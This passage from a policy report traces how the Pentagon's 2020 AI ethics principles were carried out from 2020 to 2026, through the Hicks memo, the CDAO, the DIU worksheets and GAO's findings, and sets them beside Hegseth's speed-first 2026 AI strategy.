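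Patel also ran a nine-week course called Responsible AI Champions, in which staff worked through case studies and discussed how the principles applied to their jobs. They were then supposed to teach their colleagues. FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* described a group from across the department, but all 15 people who finished the course in July came from the JAIC. Patel planned a version for the wider department in spring 2021. A separate pilot course in October for staff who buy and manage technology also covered ethics. Esper had said in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* that it would train more than 80 people.

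The most concrete technical step was the model card, a short document that records how a trained model was built and what it is for. The JAIC tested it on Project Salus and planned to use it for every project. Model cards directly apply the traceable principle, because people who had no part in building a model can consult its card. The center was also developing tools to analyze possible harms and risks, and wanted to build checkpoints for them into the Joint Common Foundation.

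There is less public evidence about testing. Jane Pinelis, who led the JAIC's test and evaluation work, said her team had tried to build ethics into "every piece" of the process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Works on Guidance for AI Ethical Principles Implementation*. That is sensible, since the reliable principle is largely about testing. But she did not say in that statement whether any system failed a test or changed because of one.

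The Booz Allen order was one of the department's first attempts to include the principles in a request for proposals. Mulchandani said there had been a "huge internal debate" about how to turn them into working code, MeriTalk reported. The principles appeared in the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes what the company must do, so they may have carried more weight than the voluntary language Shanahan had suggested in February. But the JAIC did not publish the request or its guidance to contractors, so outsiders could not check whether a company would face any penalty for ignoring the principles.

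In June 2020 the DoD Inspector General credited the JAIC with "some steps" toward a system for governing AI, including the adoption of the principles, but found that it still lacked a standard definition of AI, a reliable count of projects, and legal and privacy standards. The center had also missed a March deadline to publish its governance framework, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020). Because that deadline came only a month after Esper adopted the principles, the audit is better evidence about the JAIC's first two years than about its work on ethics.

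In January 2021, Patel told Nextgov that it would be "premature" to discuss the details of new policy (*How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy'*, 2021). She argued that people had to understand the principles before a policy could mean anything. This is a fair reason to go slowly in a department where many people knew little about AI, but it is less convincing for the JAIC itself, which was already delivering software to soldiers.

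### The board's recommendations by February 2021

Five of the board's twelve recommendations can be compared with what the department had done when Norquist left.

| Recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the principles lasting policy | Partly done | Esper's memo adopted them, but detailed policy was still in development |
| Set up a senior AI committee under the Deputy Secretary | Not done | The Responsible AI Subcommittee was part of a working group and did not report to the deputy |
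| Sort the department's uses of AI by risk | Not documented | The JAIC was developing risk tools for individual projects but announced no department-wide list |
| Review how well the department applies the principles | Not documented | RAND's interviews came too early, and the inspector general's audit was not the JAIC's own review |
| Hold a yearly conference on AI safety, security and robustness | Partly done | The JAIC held one general AI symposium |

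The symposium, on September 9 and 10, 2020, drew more than 3,000 online participants. Although the board had wanted a conference about what can go wrong, the event was mainly about adopting AI faster. Gen. John Hyten, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called speed "the critical piece in this entire process," according to JAIC's *Making AI Real*. Several speakers, including Esper and Deasy, also mentioned ethics.

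The recommendation most relevant to Norquist is the missing committee. At the symposium Esper spoke of a new "Responsible AI Committee" of leaders from across the department, but he was apparently referring to Patel's subcommittee. Congress took up a similar idea in section 236 of the 2021 act, which allowed but did not require the Secretary to create a steering committee on emerging technology with the deputy as a member. That committee would have dealt with strategy and investment, and the law gave it no specific duty on ethics. In April 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary who served on the AI commission, was still calling such a committee the "next step," according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

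## What became of the principles after Norquist left office?

The Pentagon kept the five principles and built a program around them called Responsible AI. The program moved slowly, and by April 2026 the department had finished just over half of the tasks it had set itself in 2022. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and did not mention the principles.

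### Hicks's memo and the six tenets

Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles within four months of succeeding Norquist. Her memo of May 26, 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), reprinted them and applied them to AI "of any scale," in both weapons and offices. Esper had adopted the principles under President Trump, and Hicks kept them under President Biden.

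Hicks began by calling for responsible "behavior, processes, and outcomes." Esper's version of the responsible principle had left out "outcomes," and Hicks did not restore the word there.

She then set six tenets to guide the work:

- **Governance:** oversight bodies and clear policies, both for the whole department and within each part of it.
- **Warfighter trust:** training for users, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback.
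- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and policies for managing risk from the start of a project to the end.
- **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements for a new system.
- **Responsible AI ecosystem:** cooperation with allies, companies, universities and other agencies.
- **Workforce:** recruiting, training and keeping people who understand the subject.

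The principles cover AI systems and the people who use them, while the tenets mostly cover the institution. An office could therefore set up every committee Hicks asked for and still field a biased or badly tested system.

Hicks put the JAIC in charge and created a Responsible AI Working Council to help it. The council's members were to be colonels or civilians of similar rank from the services, the Joint Staff and the main Pentagon offices. People at that level can coordinate work but can seldom overrule anyone. The Defense Innovation Board had wanted a senior committee that reported to the deputy. Hicks gave the council 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish an implementation plan, but the plan did not appear until 2022.

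### The 2022 plan and the CDAO

The plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), the services and agencies were to do most of the work and find the staff and money for it themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was naming officials to lead the work.

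The plan's main argument was that caution would speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use a system they doubt. Four years later, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That count is a rough measure of progress, since it gives naming a lead official the same weight as building a test framework.

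The JAIC was already being replaced when the plan came out. In December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Deputy Secretary created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or CDAO, to bring together the department's work on data, analytics and AI. Less than a year earlier, Norquist had put data under the chief information officer and analytics under the comptroller. The Pentagon closed the JAIC in 2022, and the CDAO's office took over its work, including Responsible AI.

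The new office also had a slow start. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two of the documents meant to define the CDAO's role were still drafts in June 2024, and that other parts of the department did not clearly understand the CDAO's responsibilities. A chartering directive has since given the CDAO primary oversight of AI policy.

At first the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The move can be defended, because that office has technical expertise and the Defense Innovation Board had wanted it to do much of the work on AI engineering. But it also put another official between the CDAO and the Deputy Secretary, the arrangement Congress had ended for the JAIC.

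### Worksheets at the Defense Innovation Unit

The best public evidence of the principles in everyday use comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies and is separate from the Defense Innovation Board. The unit started trying to apply the principles in March 2020, weeks after Esper signed them. Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that the unit released its guidelines on November 15, 2021, after 18 months of work, and meant them only for its own programs.

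The guidelines are a set of worksheets for the planning, development and deployment of a project. Companies and officials have to write down what problem the system should solve, how they will measure its performance, what harm it could do and how they will deal with errors. The 2021 report included two case studies, according to Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*. One was a healthcare project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic, and the other dealt with foreign malign influence. The unit later wrote a practice case for training about drones that deliver pizza.

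A spokesperson called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action," according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). After a year of use, the Defense Innovation Unit described them more modestly in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, which says that 11 companies tried the worksheets that year and that some were unsure whether they were law. They were not, but a contract could require a company to complete them. A completed worksheet showed only that the team had found a problem and written it down, not that anyone had fixed it.

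One company was reluctant to say how it checked for unintended bias because it feared giving away its algorithm. The unit promised to keep the answer confidential and explained that it wanted a description of the company's metrics, not its source code, which satisfied the company. In this small case, the equitable and traceable principles affected what a contractor had to disclose.

Other results were less encouraging. Some first answers were too short to be useful. Military customers rarely set aside money to monitor a system after deployment, and many had to rely on the vendor to monitor itself. The unit knew of no audit anywhere in the department of an AI system already in use. There was also no systematic way to decide which projects needed the most scrutiny, although the Defense Innovation Board had recommended sorting AI uses by risk in 2019.

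The unit also noticed that companies with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall. This is only suggestive, because there were 11 companies and the unit judged their performance itself. Good engineers may also do well at both, which would explain the pattern.

### What GAO found in October 2026

A Senate committee had asked GAO to examine how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. GAO chose 10 parts of the department and surveyed officials at each about one AI project. The 10 were the Pentagon's five military services, three agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher.

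NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes give the main results:

| Subject | Answers about the 10 projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Project requirements | Four said none were aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
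| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

Under the tenets, teams are supposed to look for risks. The four projects that had found none may not have looked hard enough, so the six with known risks are not necessarily the worst. The answers about requirements are more worrying. Requirements determine what a contractor has to deliver and what testers check, so a tenet missing from them is easy to ignore. The uncertainty about monitoring also fits what the Defense Innovation Unit had seen three years earlier, when customers were not paying for monitoring.

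GAO warned that the 10 projects it selected cannot represent the department, so the survey's "four in 10" figure is not a rate for Pentagon AI as a whole. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not have settled its monitoring plans. GAO also asked about the 2021 tenets rather than the 2020 principles, so the results do not show whether any of the systems was biased, poorly tested or hard to switch off. Officials answered between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so the survey cannot measure its effect.

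GAO's findings about the CDAO have implications for the whole department, which the office supports. In 2023 the department authorized 10 Responsible AI positions there, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three were filled, and CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization that followed the August 2025 move.

The working council had also stopped meeting. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO as writing that CDAO officials "acknowledged that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025." The officials blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Since some of that work was about risk, the gap looks more like a shortage of people than a loss of interest. But officials at four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could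 have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble learning from other components while setting up their own oversight. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that says what it must do or how often it must meet.

Some of the difficulties were practical. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many of the riskier military uses are likely to be. The Air Force said some companies disclosed too little about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models, which makes the traceable principle hard to apply.

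GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email but had done neither by October 22, eight days after the report came out. It did not answer NPR's question about its schedule. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI. The department has been slow to act on such recommendations before. GAO had earlier asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department partially agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but a year later it had no further update.

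Czyz said the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day," not a department instruction. Esper also adopted the principles by memo rather than by instruction.

### Hegseth's strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, committed in this six-page memo to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven fast-moving projects. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Another gives leading commercial models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel.

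Hegseth devoted one paragraph to responsible AI and gave the term a largely new meaning. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models whose makers do not restrict lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The paragraph does not mention testing, human judgment or switching a system off.

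Hegseth also told the under secretary for research and engineering to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements." The principles come from a Secretary's memo, not a statute, so the board could probably waive requirements based on them unless Congress has separately put the same duty into law. The law of war binds the department whatever the board decides. The CDAO has reported to this under secretary since August 2025, so one official now oversees both the board and the office that promotes Responsible AI.

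Hegseth ordered the CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with the strategy, which could include the principles and Hicks's memo. But the strategy does not revise or withdraw either of them. Nine months later, GAO reported no such change and still described Responsible AI as the way the department implements the 2020 principles. The principles remain Pentagon policy, at least formally.

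The department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the "any lawful use" rule. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny reported. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel label under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The 2020 principles do not settle who is right, because they set duties for the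 department and do not address limits a supplier might want.

### The strategy beside the principles

The sharpest conflict is with the reliable principle, which calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers," and he wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Each new model can behave differently from the last, so the department would have to quickly retest every time. A general-purpose model available to three million people also has no single well-defined use to test. The strategy does call for constant field trials with fast feedback from operators, which will catch some faults, but only after people have started to rely on the system.

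Both documents address bias, but the equitable principle concerns unintended bias and the strategy concerns deliberate ideological tuning. A benchmark for truthful answers would not reveal that an image detector mistakes farm trucks for military ones.

The strategy helps somewhat with traceability by requiring data catalogs and documented interfaces. These would help engineers connect systems and replace their parts, but they would not necessarily show how a company trained its model, which was the Air Force's complaint.

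On the responsible principle, Hegseth's call for a "single accountable leader" for each of his seven projects is clearer than anything in the 2020 text. But he planned to judge the projects largely by speed, use and effect on the mission, so those leaders will have less reason to slow down and take care. The governable principle requires that people be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the strategy does not discuss how to do this. Its preference for replaceable parts could make it easier to remove a bad model, if someone is monitoring the model closely enough to notice the problem.

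Hegseth justifies all this by arguing that military AI is a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In January he told an audience at SpaceX that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles took months or years. He also argued in the strategy that commercial models are becoming more robust. If so, an office that spends a year approving a model may end up with one that is weaker and less safe than the latest version.

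Critics reply that some mistakes cannot be fixed in a later update. NPR noted that AI researchers and international organizations have long wanted strict rules for AI in weapons that may act unpredictably or with little human control, because such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and make wars escalate quickly. An adversary's speed does not reduce those dangers and may increase them.

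Hegseth has a point about committees. The Responsible AI program produced its main plan late, left much of it unfinished and let its council lapse for most of a year. But the checks were fairly quick. The Defense Innovation Unit estimated that a worksheet took about two to six hours at each stage, although specialists had to review the answers. Quantifind was one of the companies that tried the guidelines, and its co-founder John Stockton told Vergun that they might speed up adoption by exposing serious problems early. He had an interest in pleasing a customer, but his view matches the 2022 plan's. A shortage of specialists is easier to fix than a slow committee, and the department already has seven authorized positions to fill.

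The strategy's greatest weakness is that it applies the same urgency to every kind of AI. Hegseth's argument for speed is much stronger for a chatbot in a personnel office than for an agent that helps direct attacks. The chatbot's mistakes waste time and may lead to unfair treatment, but a person can usually correct them, whereas a faulty agent could kill people before anyone notices the error.
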